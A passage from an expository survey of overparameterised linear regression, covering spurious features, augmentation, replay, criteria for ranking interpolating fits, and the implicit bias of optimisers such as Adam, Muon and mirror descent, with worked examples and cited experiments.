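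They tested the idea by training a small network on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities to predict whether the person wore lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. The accuracies are averages over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of images | With the earrings feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
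| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy also fell slightly on toxic comments, from 90.1% to 89.0%, and on pairs of handwritten digits, from 92.7% to 92.1%. The digit experiment is the closest to the theory. The network had to name the left digit, and the spurious feature was the label of the right digit, which matched the left one 90% of the time. Removing this feature left both images in place, so no information about either digit was lost, and the accuracy gap shrank with more training data. The comments are less clear evidence, because some are toxic only towards certain groups, and removing the group's name loses information that the label depends on.

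Self-training also helps here. In the linear theory, a model without the spurious feature makes exactly the same predictions as the full model if it is trained to match them on enough unlabelled inputs. In the experiments, self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy on the photographs and all of it on the digits.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, extend the analysis to noisy labels and to spurious features that vary partly on their own. With more samples than features, least squares without a penalty learns no dependence on the spurious features, on average over the noise. Ridge regression does learn one. Under their conditions, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where this dependence still increases with the penalty. The dependence lowers the test error while the correlation persists, but raises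 it on new inputs where the correlation no longer holds. They also prove that certain overparameterised models with random nonlinear features predict almost like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when they interpolate, so these models pick up spurious correlations without an explicit penalty.

### Adding copies that preserve the label

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training inputs, such as rotated images, and keeps their labels. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) study linear regression where the alterations do not change the true function's value. Training on every altered copy then gives the same fit as using only the features that the alterations leave unchanged. This can raise the risk when the discarded features correlate strongly with the retained ones, much as removing a spurious feature can.

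Lawrence and colleagues find that augmentation always helps when there are fewer features than samples, but can hurt overparameterised models even if altered and original inputs are equally common. The earlier formula for isotropic Gaussian features shows one way this can happen. One example has 200 samples and 1,000 features, 220 of them invariant, with ‖θ*‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. Augmentation reduces the usable features to 220, close to the number of samples, where the risk peaks. The expected excess risk rises from 0.86 to 2.72, whereas without noise it would fall from 0.80 to 0.09. With isotropic features, extra data is therefore safe only when the labels are noiseless, and here every copy repeats the noise in the original label.

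For other kinds of augmentation, *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* shows that the test error depends on the augmentation scheme only through its first- and second-order statistics when n and d grow in proportion.

### Replaying old samples

A model that learns several tasks in sequence often gets worse at the earlier ones. A common remedy, called replay, mixes some old samples into the new training data. In *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove that replay can worsen this forgetting in linear regression without noise, even when one coefficient vector solves every task.

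Their construction needs only three samples. For example, let the true coefficients be (0, 2, −1). The first task has the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (⅔, ⅓, ⅔), both with label 0, so gradient descent from zero stays at zero. The second task has the input (0, 0, 1) with label −1, and training on it moves the fit to (0, 0, −1). The total squared error on the first task is then 0.44, all of it from the input (⅔, ⅓, ⅔). If training on the second task also replays that input, the fit becomes (0.8, 0.4, −1). This fits the replayed input exactly but is off by 0.8 on the other input from the first task, so the total squared error on that task rises to 0.64.

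Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that, in high enough dimensions, even replaying randomly chosen old samples increases the average error on the first task for some pairs of tasks. Replay cannot increase this error on average if the angles between the two tasks' nullspaces are all at least 45° and θ* is a random Gaussian vector.

A similar pattern appeared in a small network trained on handwritten digits. When the network learned to separate 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two old samples made it forget more of the first task, and replay helped only with four or more samples. When the same digits were paired as 0 and 1, then 6 and 7, replay consistently helped.

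## Measures that rank exact fits without test data

All exact fits to a data set have the same training error, so a ranking needs some other information. The training labels can't supply it. Suppose a score computed from X, y and the coefficients rates the interpolant θ₁ above the interpolant θ₂. The labels could have come from true coefficients θ₁ without noise. The excess risk of θ₁ is then 0, and that of θ₂ is

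D = (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀΣ(θ₁ − θ₂).

But if the true coefficients were θ₂, the labels would be exactly the same and the two risks would be swapped. Whichever fit the score rates as better therefore has the higher risk in one of these cases, unless D = 0.

The Bayesian odds between two fits after seeing the data are the prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. Two interpolants have equal likelihoods, so the data do not change the odds between them. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, point out that the prior therefore matters more among interpolants than in classical problems.

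If Σ is known, for instance from unlabelled inputs, we can calculate the size of D and see whether the choice between fits matters much. Deciding which fit is better also requires an assumption about θ* or some new labels. With m held-out samples and Gaussian prediction errors, the estimated squared error of a fit has a relative standard error of √(2/m), or 14% for 100 samples. The measures below are meant to rank fits without setting samples aside.

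### Bounds for all short interpolants

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, bound the error of every interpolant of length at most B. As before, T = R + σ² is the total squared error on new data. For Gaussian features and noise, and B at least ‖θ*‖, they prove that with high probability all these interpolants satisfy

T ≤ B² Tr(Σ)/n,

up to a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. Tr(Σ) is the average squared length of an input.

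The proof replaces the n equations Xθ = y with a single inequality. Roughly, an interpolant with total error T can exist only if nT ≤ (hᵀ(θ − θ*))², where h is one random vector with the same distribution as an input. For vectors θ of length B, hᵀθ is at most B‖h‖, which is about B√Tr(Σ), and hᵀθ* is small in comparison. Squaring and dividing by n gives the bound.

For isotropic features at a fixed γ, we can compare the bound with the exact risk of the minimum-norm fit. A more general theorem of Koehler and colleagues removes the condition on B in this limit. The squared length of the fit approaches r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), and Tr(Σ)/n = γ, so the bound is r² + σ²γ/(γ − 1). This exceeds the true T by r²/γ, so the bound is nearly exact when γ is large, but it can still rank designs wrongly. With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the bound falls from 1.50 at γ = 2 to 1.28 at γ = 10, while the true error rises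 from 1.00 to 1.18.

When a few directions have much higher variance than the rest, Koehler and colleagues can leave them out of the trace and use only the tail sum S. In the earlier design with 100 samples, ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.0001, the minimum-norm fit has a squared length of about 3.2 when σ² = 0.25. Without its correction factor, the bound is then 0.32, close to the true error of 0.28. But with the constant that Koehler and colleagues prove, the guarantee holds only with more than 43,000 samples when there are ten high-variance directions.

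The bound also applies to interpolants slightly longer than the shortest one. If the minimum-norm bound approaches σ², an interpolant 10% longer has a total error of at most about 1.21σ². The extra length can increase the error because tail coefficients can cancel the effect of a wrong high-variance coefficient on the training predictions. In the same design, cancelling an error of size a takes tail coefficients with a squared length of about na²/S = 10a².

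### Bounds that use only the fitted vector

The bound of Koehler and colleagues requires Tr(Σ) and Gaussian inputs. In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, Bartlett and Long (2020) asked whether a bound is possible without such knowledge of the population. They considered bounds on the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit that depend only on the fitted vector, n and the required confidence. They required each bound to hold for every light-tailed population on a fixed scale and not to get much worse as n grows.

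They prove that every bound of this kind is sometimes very loose. For some Gaussian populations, the true excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most n the bound exceeds a positive constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof uses two populations that lead to the same fitted vectors. In the first, the inputs are Gaussian, with one high-variance direction and about n² directions of tiny variance, so overfitting is benign. The second contains only a finite list of inputs drawn from such a Gaussian. The list's length is a constant multiple of n, so new inputs often repeat training inputs. At an input that occurred once in training, the fit predicts the noisy training label, and the squared difference from a new label averages 2σ² instead of σ², so the excess risk cannot vanish.

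Averaging the labels of repeated inputs does not change the minimum-norm fit, and it gives the data the same distribution as a sample from the first population, which has Gaussian inputs. A bound large enough for the finite list is therefore far too large for the Gaussian inputs.

Koehler and colleagues reply that the bounds ruled out here do not use the training error or the noise level. Their theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, which excludes the finite list. A short coefficient vector can therefore guarantee a low error only under assumptions about the population.

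### Rescaled features

The length of a coefficient vector depends on the units of the features. In the earlier example, the training input is (1, 1) and the label is 2. If we change the unit of the second feature so that its values become ten times as large, the second coefficient of each fit is divided by ten and no prediction changes. The table uses true coefficients (1, 1) and isotropic features, both in the original units.

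| Exact fit in original units | Squared length | Squared length after rescaling | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.01 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 0.04 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

After rescaling, the fit (0, 2) has a much smaller norm than the perfect fit (1, 1). The new minimum-norm fit is close to (0, 2), at (0.02, 1.98) in the original units, and has an excess risk of 1.92. Multiplying all features by the same number would not change the order of the fits. Standardising the features removes the dependence on units but amounts to a prior belief that the standardised coefficients are of similar size.

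### Leave-one-out error

Leave-one-out error is the mean squared error of leave-one-out cross-validation, the method mentioned earlier for choosing λ. For the minimum-norm rule, we can compute it from a single fit. The usual shortcut for ridge regression divides each training residual by a number that depends on X and λ, but for an exact fit both are zero. Hastie and colleagues rewrite the ratio before letting λ go to zero. With K = XXᵀ, the leave-one-out residual for sample i becomes

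[K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

A direct argument gives the same result. Let p be the prediction at xᵢ of the minimum-norm fit to the other samples. If the i-th label were p instead of yᵢ, that fit would interpolate all n samples, and it would be the shortest vector to do so. It is a weighted sum of the other inputs, so the weight on xᵢ is zero. The weights of a minimum-norm fit are K⁻¹ times the labels, which means

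[K⁻¹y]ᵢ − (yᵢ − p)[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ = 0.

Solving for yᵢ − p gives the formula.

For example, the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) give K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. With y = (1, 2), K⁻¹y = (0, 1), both diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are ⅔, and the leave-one-out residuals are 0 and 1.5. Refitting gives the same residuals. Without the first sample, the fit is (1, 0, 1), which correctly predicts 1 at the first input. Without the second, it is (½, ½, 0), which predicts ½ at the second input, where the label is 2. The mean squared leave-one-out error is 1.125.

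The formula contains only X and y, so it evaluates the minimum-norm rule, not an arbitrary exact fit. Another exact fit here is (2, −1, 0), which gradient descent reaches when it starts from the nullspace vector (1, −1, −1). Computing a leave-one-out error for this fit requires specifying how the rule would act on one sample. If gradient descent starts from the same vector each time, the residuals are again 0 and 1.5, because the starting vector predicts zero at both training inputs. But if the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the features are isotropic, the minimum-norm fit has no excess risk and (2, −1, 0) has an excess risk of 3. Leave-one-out error does not detect this difference because the starting vector was chosen using both inputs, including the one later removed. It would be a fair test of a starting vector chosen without looking at the data.

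On average over data sets, leave-one-out error equals the total error of the same rule trained on n − 1 samples. Cross-validation with larger held-out groups can be very inaccurate near the peak. In the earlier example with 200 samples and 220 features, the minimum-norm fit has an expected excess risk of 2.72. After subtracting σ², the leave-one-out estimate is 2.58, while the five-fold estimate is 0.95 because each fit uses only 160 samples, which is further from the peak.

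Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, extend the formula to several classes and to classification accuracy. They report that it reproduces double descent and the effect of random labels for networks wide enough to behave like kernel machines. For rules without a closed form, computing the exact leave-one-out error takes about as much work as n fits. *RandALO* (2024) covers faster approximations for linear models with other penalties.

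### Stability when one sample is removed

*For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* (Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio, 2020) studies how much the error on a training sample rises, on average, when that sample is removed from the training set. An exact fit has zero error on the sample before removal, so for squared error this average rise is the expected leave-one-out error. The paper derives an upper bound on it and proves that the bound is smallest when the fits with and without the sample both have no nullspace component.

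A smaller upper bound on test error does not imply a smaller test error, so such a bound does not show that the minimum-norm fit has the lowest test error of all exact fits. In the two-feature example with true coefficients (5, −3), the minimum-norm fit had the highest risk of the three fits compared.

Their simulation used 200 samples, 1,000 isotropic Gaussian features and noiseless labels. They added nullspace vectors of increasing length to the minimum-norm fit, and the average test error over 100 trials rose with their length. The earlier error formula predicts this rise for vectors in random directions, but not for short vectors that point towards the missing signal.

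### Why the curvature of the loss cannot help

A popular idea about neural networks is that flat minima of the training loss generalise better than sharp ones. The squared loss of a linear model has the same curvature at every exact fit, because the curvature depends only on X. Flatness therefore can't rank fits to the same data, although it can differ between problems with different X.

### The interpolating information criterion

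Hodgkinson and colleagues compare models by how probable the observed labels are under each model's prior. Classical criteria such as the Bayesian information criterion approximate this probability for many samples and few parameters, and the approximation fails when d > n. For a linear model, the calculation is short. Suppose the coefficients are independent Gaussian draws with variance τ² and the labels have no noise. Then y is Gaussian with covariance τ²K, and twice its negative log density is, up to a constant,

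n ln τ² + ln det K + ‖X⁺y‖²/τ².

The best τ² is ‖X⁺y‖²/n. Substituting it, dividing by n and dropping constants gives the interpolating information criterion:

IIC = ln ‖X⁺y‖² + (1/n) ln det K − ln n.

Lower values are better. Multiplying all features by c lowers the first term by 2 ln c and raises the second by the same amount, so the criterion does not change.

For isotropic features we can compare it with the exact risk. The last two terms together approach γ ln γ − (γ − 1) ln(γ − 1) − 1. With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the limits are:

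| γ | Squared length | Norm bound on T | IIC | True T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.41 | 3.75 | 0.56 | 2.84 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.75 | 0.11 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 1.18 |

The length and the norm bound keep falling as γ grows, but the IIC falls and then rises, as the true error does. The IIC is lowest near γ = 1.8, close to the true error's minimum at γ = 2. These comparisons are between designs of different sizes. For a single design, det K is constant, so it cannot affect the choice among exact fits.

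*A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (Hu and Hodgkinson, 2026) extends the criterion to fits that minimise an ℓp norm, for p = 1 and p ≥ 2. It splits the criterion into a regularisation term, which depends on the norm of the fit, and a sharpness term containing (1/n) ln det K. For p > 2, the sharpness term also includes (p − 2)/n times the sum of ln |θⱼ|, which, unlike ln det K, varies between fits. This sum comes from the curvature of the prior, not of the loss. For p = 1, the sharpness term includes the volume of nullspace moves that raise the ℓ1 norm by at most 1, assuming no non-zero coefficient changes sign. The formula for p > 2 works only up to d = np/(p − 2), which is three features per sample for p = 3.

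The IIC was tested on seven image data sets and one of facial temperatures, using random sines and cosines of the inputs as features. For each of p = 1, 2 and 3, the rank correlation between the IIC and the test error as d varied was 0.94 or higher on the images and between 0.79 and 0.85 on the temperatures. As d grew, the regularisation term fell for every p. The sharpness term rose for p = 2 and 3 but fell for p = 1.

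These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the IIC fell steadily as d grew on the temperature data, so counting the features would have ranked the models about as well. A harder test used polynomial features on the same data, for which the test error has no second descent. In that test, the IIC followed the changes in test error instead of falling steadily.

*A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (2023) connects the criterion to a bound on test risk. Hu and Hodgkinson's version of the bound covers the average risk of random posterior draws, not the risk of the single fit with the smallest norm. It divides the negative log probability of the labels by √n, but that log probability term usually grows in proportion to n, so the bound may help to rank models but is too loose to guarantee a low error. The reported correlations compare different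 values of d under one norm. They do not test whether the criterion picks the better of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 fits to the same X and y, which differ only in their nullspace components.

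## Experiments on optimisers and starting weights

People who train large models usually select a fit through their combined choice of optimiser, step size and starting weights, rather than by choosing a norm. We can often work out exactly which fit these choices lead to in linear regression, but the evidence for networks is experimental, because a network's features change during training and it has no fixed nullspace.

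### The frozen part of the starting weights

As explained earlier, gradient descent keeps the nullspace part of its starting weights θ₀ in the final fit. If θ₀ points in a random direction and the features are isotropic, this part adds on average

(1 − 1/γ)‖θ₀‖²

to the excess risk. With γ = 2 and ‖θ₀‖² = 4, it adds 2. If the true coefficients have length 1 and the labels have no noise, the average excess risk rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while predicting zero everywhere has a risk of 1.

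Advani and Saxe derived how the error changes during training. Take an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue u. Let a be the component of the true coefficients along it, a₀ the component of the starting weights, and z a noise term with variance σ². After training for time t with very small steps, the remaining error in that direction is

(a − a₀)e^(−ut) − (z/√u)(1 − e^(−ut)).

In directions where u is positive, training gradually removes the influence of the starting weights and replaces it with fitted noise. In directions where u is zero, which make up the nullspace of X, the error stays at a − a₀ however long training lasts. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace.

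Simulations tested the theory with 300 features, a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, and 150, 300 or 600 samples. Over 20 trials at each sample size, training and test errors closely followed the predicted curves. The weights started at zero, so the simulations tested the predictions for noise and missing signal but not the effect of large starting weights.

Advani and Saxe estimated how much error remains after good early stopping when the starting weights vary in size. When label noise is low and γ > 1, the excess risk is about (r² + ‖θ₀‖²)(1 − 1/γ), where r² is the squared length of θ*. When γ < 1, the starting weights have no lasting effect. At γ = 1 there is almost no frozen subspace, but large starting weights still increase the error because training has to stop before their influence has faded.

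### Minnorm training

Bansal, Advani and colleagues (2018), in *Minnorm training*, proposed an algorithm that removes the frozen part. It looks for the smallest weights that fit every training label exactly. Each sample has a multiplier αᵢ, which grows or shrinks with the sample's remaining error. For a linear model, the weight update with step size s is

θ ← θ − s[θ − Xᵀα − ρXᵀ(y − Xθ)],

where ρ is a constant that damps oscillations. The last two terms in the brackets lie in the row space, so each step multiplies the nullspace part of θ by 1 − s. With s = 0.01, less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps.

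An ordinary penalty on the squared length of the weights also shrinks the nullspace part, but it leaves some training error. A smaller penalty leaves less error but shrinks the nullspace part more slowly. Bansal and colleagues showed this trade-off in a chain of two weights, where their own method avoided it and reached the smallest exact fit.

The main linear experiment used three-layer linear networks with 300 hidden units, 150 training samples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. With gradient descent, the test error rose with the size of the starting weights, but with Minnorm training, the average test error over 20 runs was the same at every starting size. The Minnorm error also matched that of a network whose frozen part had been removed by hand.

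They then trained a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 800 units on 50,000 MNIST digits. They used 10,000 more images to choose the stopping time and the strength of the weight penalty (weight decay), and another 10,000 for testing. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1.82% |
| The same, with weight decay | 1.74% |
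| Minnorm, all samples in each step | 1.52% |
| Minnorm, small batches | 1.46% |

The best Minnorm version made about 36 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images than plain stochastic gradient descent. The linear theory doesn't establish that removing frozen weights caused this gain, because Minnorm training shrinks all the network's weights and changes the features it learns. Bansal and colleagues recommend the method only when the labels are accurate, because it fits every label exactly.

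### A problem on which adaptive optimisers fail

The adaptive optimisers AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam divide each coordinate's step by a running measure of the size of its past gradients, so a coordinate with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) constructed a classification problem on which this scaling leads to an exact fit that predicts new data poorly.

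The labels are +1 or −1, with +1 more common. Each input has three kinds of features:

- The first feature equals the label, so it is enough for perfect classification.
- The second and third features are always 1.
- Each sample also has features of its own that equal 1 for that sample and 0 for all others. A positive sample has one of these and a negative sample has five.

All the optimisers start from zero and minimise squared error, so the first gradient is a multiple of Xᵀy. The adaptive methods divide each entry of the gradient by its own size, which leaves only its sign, so their first step is along sign(Xᵀy). In this problem X sign(Xᵀy) = 4y, so the next gradient is also a multiple of Xᵀy, and the adaptive methods' weights stay proportional to sign(Xᵀy) throughout training. They end at sign(Xᵀy)/4, which fits every label exactly.

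Gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm interpolant. With 60 positive and 40 negative training samples, solving the equations for the two fits gives these values:

| | Gradient descent | Adaptive methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first feature | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Weight on each constant feature | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Prediction for a new positive input | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Prediction for a new negative input | −0.94 | 0.25 |
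| Squared length of the fit | 0.97 | 16.4 |

The adaptive fit classifies every new input as positive. It classifies negative training inputs correctly only because of features unique to each sample, and a new input has different features. The fit's error rate on new inputs is therefore the share of negative inputs in the population, which can be as close to one half as we like, whereas gradient descent makes no errors.

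The adaptive fit is also the exact fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm. Any exact fit θ satisfies yᵀXθ = ‖y‖², and yᵀXθ is at most ‖Xᵀy‖₁‖θ‖∞. So ‖θ‖∞ is at least ‖y‖²/‖Xᵀy‖₁, and the adaptive fit attains this lower bound.

The argument applies only when X sign(Xᵀy) is a multiple of y, which is rarely true of measured data. It shows that adaptive methods can fail badly, not that they usually do. If the true coefficients had been sign(Xᵀy)/4, the adaptive methods would have recovered them exactly, but gradient descent would not have.

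### Adaptive optimisers on networks

Wilson and colleagues also compared the optimisers on four network tasks, with five random starts each. On CIFAR-10 images, stochastic gradient descent had a test error of 7.65%, and the best adaptive method, RMSProp, had 9.60%. Stochastic gradient descent also did best at predicting the text of *War and Peace* character by character, but RMSProp did nearly as well. On one sentence-parsing task, the best scores on held-out data were 91.24 for stochastic gradient descent and 91.11 for Adam.

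The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about the choice among exact fits, because the adaptive methods also finished with higher training error. A second parsing task is more relevant, because Adam had one of the best training curves on it but the worst results on held-out data.

The main objection to these comparisons is incomplete tuning. Wilson and colleagues tried at least five initial step sizes for each method and tuned how the step size decayed, but left the other settings at their defaults. One of these is ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor. If ε is large, the divisor is nearly the same for every coordinate and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. A fully tuned Adam should therefore do at least about as well as gradient descent with momentum. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues tuned more of the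 settings, and the difference in test error on the CIFAR-10 task disappeared.

### Mirror descent as a choice of norm

Mirror descent lets the user choose which norm the optimiser favours. It takes a strictly convex function ψ, called the potential, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(θ) instead of to θ:

∇ψ(θ_new) = ∇ψ(θ) + s Xᵀ(y − Xθ).

Mirror descent with ψ(θ) = ‖θ‖²/2 is ordinary gradient descent. Each step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to ∇ψ(θ), so if training starts where ∇ψ is zero and converges to an exact fit, ∇ψ(θ) ends in the row space. It is then perpendicular to every nullspace vector, so ψ has zero slope in every direction within the set of exact fits. Because ψ is convex, training has reached the exact fit with the smallest ψ.

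Any other start leads to the exact fit closest to it in Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from ψ. *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (Azizan, Lale and Hassibi, 2019) states this result for linear models, with a condition on the step size that guarantees convergence.

The table applies it to the earlier example with one training input (1, 0.5) and label 2. The potential is the sum of |θⱼ|^q/q, the features are isotropic, and training starts from zero.

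| q | Exact fit | Excess risk if the truth is (2, 0) | Excess risk if the truth is (1.33, 1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | (2.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | 2.22 |
| 2 (gradient descent) | (1.60, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | (1.48, 1.04) | 1.36 | 0.10 |
| 10 | (1.37, 1.27) | 2.00 | 0.01 |

A small q gives a sparse fit, and a large q gives coefficients of similar size. Which fit is better depends on θ*, as in the theory of the best norm.

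### Mirror descent on ResNet-18

Azizan and colleagues used the same four kinds of potential to train ResNet-18, a standard image network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They trained it from eight random starts near zero until it classified every training image correctly. The ℓ10 version consistently had the highest test accuracy and the ℓ1 version (q slightly above 1) the lowest. Azizan and colleagues had thought ℓ1 might do well, since pruning a network's weights can help generalisation. On MNIST, all four versions reached about 99% or more.

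They also tested whether each version ended at the nearest fit, as in the linear theory. From one start on CIFAR-10, the Euclidean measure of distance travelled was 562 for gradient descent, 1,240 for the ℓ3 version, 3,150 for ℓ1 and 6,890 for ℓ10. In every comparison, the fit a version reached from a given start was the closest to that start in that version's own divergence. These comparisons cover only the fits they found, since nobody can search all the exact fits of a network. Their theorem for networks is approximate and assumes that training starts close to an exact fit.

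The ℓ10 result did not hold in general. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023) reports ResNet-18 accuracies of 93.90% for stochastic gradient descent, 94.01% for ℓ3 and 93.55% for ℓ10. According to Varma and Hassibi, the ranking of potentials in this line of experiments varied across models and data sets.

Azizan and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, a classification loss that keeps falling as the weights grow. Their networks therefore had equal training accuracy but not necessarily equal training loss, so they were not exact fits in the sense used for linear regression.

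### Adam and Muon in linear regression

Muon is a 2024 optimiser for weight matrices that developers have used to pretrain very large language models. It averages the gradient matrix over recent steps, then replaces the average with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but singular values all close to 1. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) compares Muon with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and serves as a simple stand-in for Adam.

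They consider a linear model with several outputs, a coefficient matrix W and a single training input x, so that an exact fit satisfies Wx = y. Both methods start from zero, with step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. Muon is simplified to exact singular values of 1 and no averaging. The limits are

sign descent: W = y sign(x)ᵀ/‖x‖₁

Muon: W = yxᵀ/‖x‖².

Sign descent gives the exact fit whose largest entry is as small as possible. Muon gives the exact fit with the smallest spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. For the input (1, 0.5) and label 2, sign descent gives the weights (1.33, 1.33) and Muon gives (1.6, 0.8).

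If Muon and gradient descent start from the same weights and both converge to an exact fit, they reach the same one, whether there is one training input or many. Each row of the gradient matrix is a weighted sum of training inputs, and Muon only recombines these rows, so its updates stay in the row space of the training data. If it starts from zero, the exact fit it reaches is the minimum-norm interpolant for every output. From other starting weights, both optimisers leave the nullspace part of the weights unchanged. Adam and sign descent can change it, because taking signs can move the coefficients out of the row space.

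With more than one input, the limit of sign descent can depend on the step size. For example, on the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) with labels 1 and 3, sign descent with a constant step of 1 goes from zero to (1, 1, 1) and then to (0, 1, 2), which fits both labels. With very small steps it ends near (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm. Gradient descent ends at (−0.33, 1.33, 1.67) for every step size small enough for it to converge.

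Gradient descent loses this independence when the same linear model has redundant weights. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies models in which each coefficient is a product of several weights. It shows that finite steps introduce an error term no larger than a multiple of the largest step size.

### Learning-rate schedules in classification

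The latest theory of Adam is about classification, where the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, if the step size decays fast enough, Adam is biased towards a large margin in the ℓ∞ norm and Muon towards a large margin in a spectral norm. The margin is the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) over the training points when the weights are scaled to norm 1 in the given norm. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges and that every training point is eventually classified correctly.

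For networks, "favours" means that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, which points with a smaller margin can also satisfy. In a linear model, these conditions guarantee the largest margin.

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this work and shows that Adam's implicit bias changes when the step size falls more slowly. The paper sets ε to zero and lets the step size vary as t^p at training time t. L is the number of layers, so a linear model has L = 1.

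| L | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ∞ margin under an extra condition | No fixed norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p < 0 | 0 to 1/2 | p > 1/2 |
| 2 | p < −1/2 | −1/2 to 0 | p > 0 |
| 3 | p < −2/3 | −2/3 to −1/6 | p > −1/6 |

The extra condition is that the gradient converges to a direction with no zero entries. A constant step size has p = 0, so the ℓ∞ result can hold for a linear classifier but fails for linear networks with three or more layers. In the last column, Adam's divisors settle at relative sizes that depend on the training path, so the limit favours a Euclidean margin whose weighting also depends on that path. Changing only the starting weights can change the final direction.

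These results make it risky to describe Adam simply as an ℓ∞ method. The constant ε in Adam's divisor also matters. As the gradients shrink towards zero, any fixed positive ε eventually dominates the divisor, and earlier theoretical work found that Adam then favours the ordinary Euclidean margin. In practice, though, ε usually stays negligible throughout training.

### Switching optimisers for fine-tuning

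Fine-tuning starts from weights that contain useful knowledge, so preserving part of them can help. Qu and colleagues trained two language models of 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned them to similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model with each optimiser on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition.

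The table gives perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out text, divided by its value before fine-tuning. Lower is better. Each number is an average over three runs at the best step size.

| Fine-tuning method | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
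| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Each model performed best when fine-tuned with the same optimiser used in pretraining, though switching optimisers hurt performance less with LoRA. Switching also lowered the best step size, which suggests that large updates with a different optimiser do more damage to what the model has learned.

The penalty varied on larger tests. Llama 2-7B, a language model pretrained with Adam, scored 61.7% on grade-school mathematics after full fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Its scores on commonsense questions were almost equal, at 67.5% with Adam and 67.6% with Muon. With LoRA, its mathematics score was 59.6% with either optimiser. T5-Base, a smaller model pretrained with a variant of Adam, averaged 89.1% accuracy on five language tasks with Adam and 88.8% with Muon.

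In linear regression, Muon preserves the nullspace part of the starting weights, while sign descent can change it. Muon should therefore disturb the old knowledge less, whichever optimiser did the pretraining. In the experiments, however, Muon did better only on the model that Muon had pretrained, so the linear nullspace argument can't explain the results on its own. Qu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in the structure of the pretrained weights. They found that Muon's weight matrices spread their size over more singular directions than Adam's, but they did not isolate this difference as the cause.

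## Studies on battery, gene and stock-market data

With laboratory or market data, a linear model's true coefficients are unknown, so its out-of-sample error can only be estimated from held-out data. Researchers have studied heavily overparameterised linear models of battery life, gene activity and stock returns, with γ of about 24, 49 and 1,000 respectively.

### Reading coefficients when the data leave them open

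*Interpretation of High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Schaeffer, Chueh and colleagues, 2023) uses test data from 124 lithium iron phosphate batteries. The label is a battery's cycle life, the number of cycles before its capacity drops below 80% of the nominal value. Each input is a curve of the change in discharge capacity between the 10th and 100th cycles at 1,000 voltages. With 41 training batteries, the nullspace has at least 959 dimensions.

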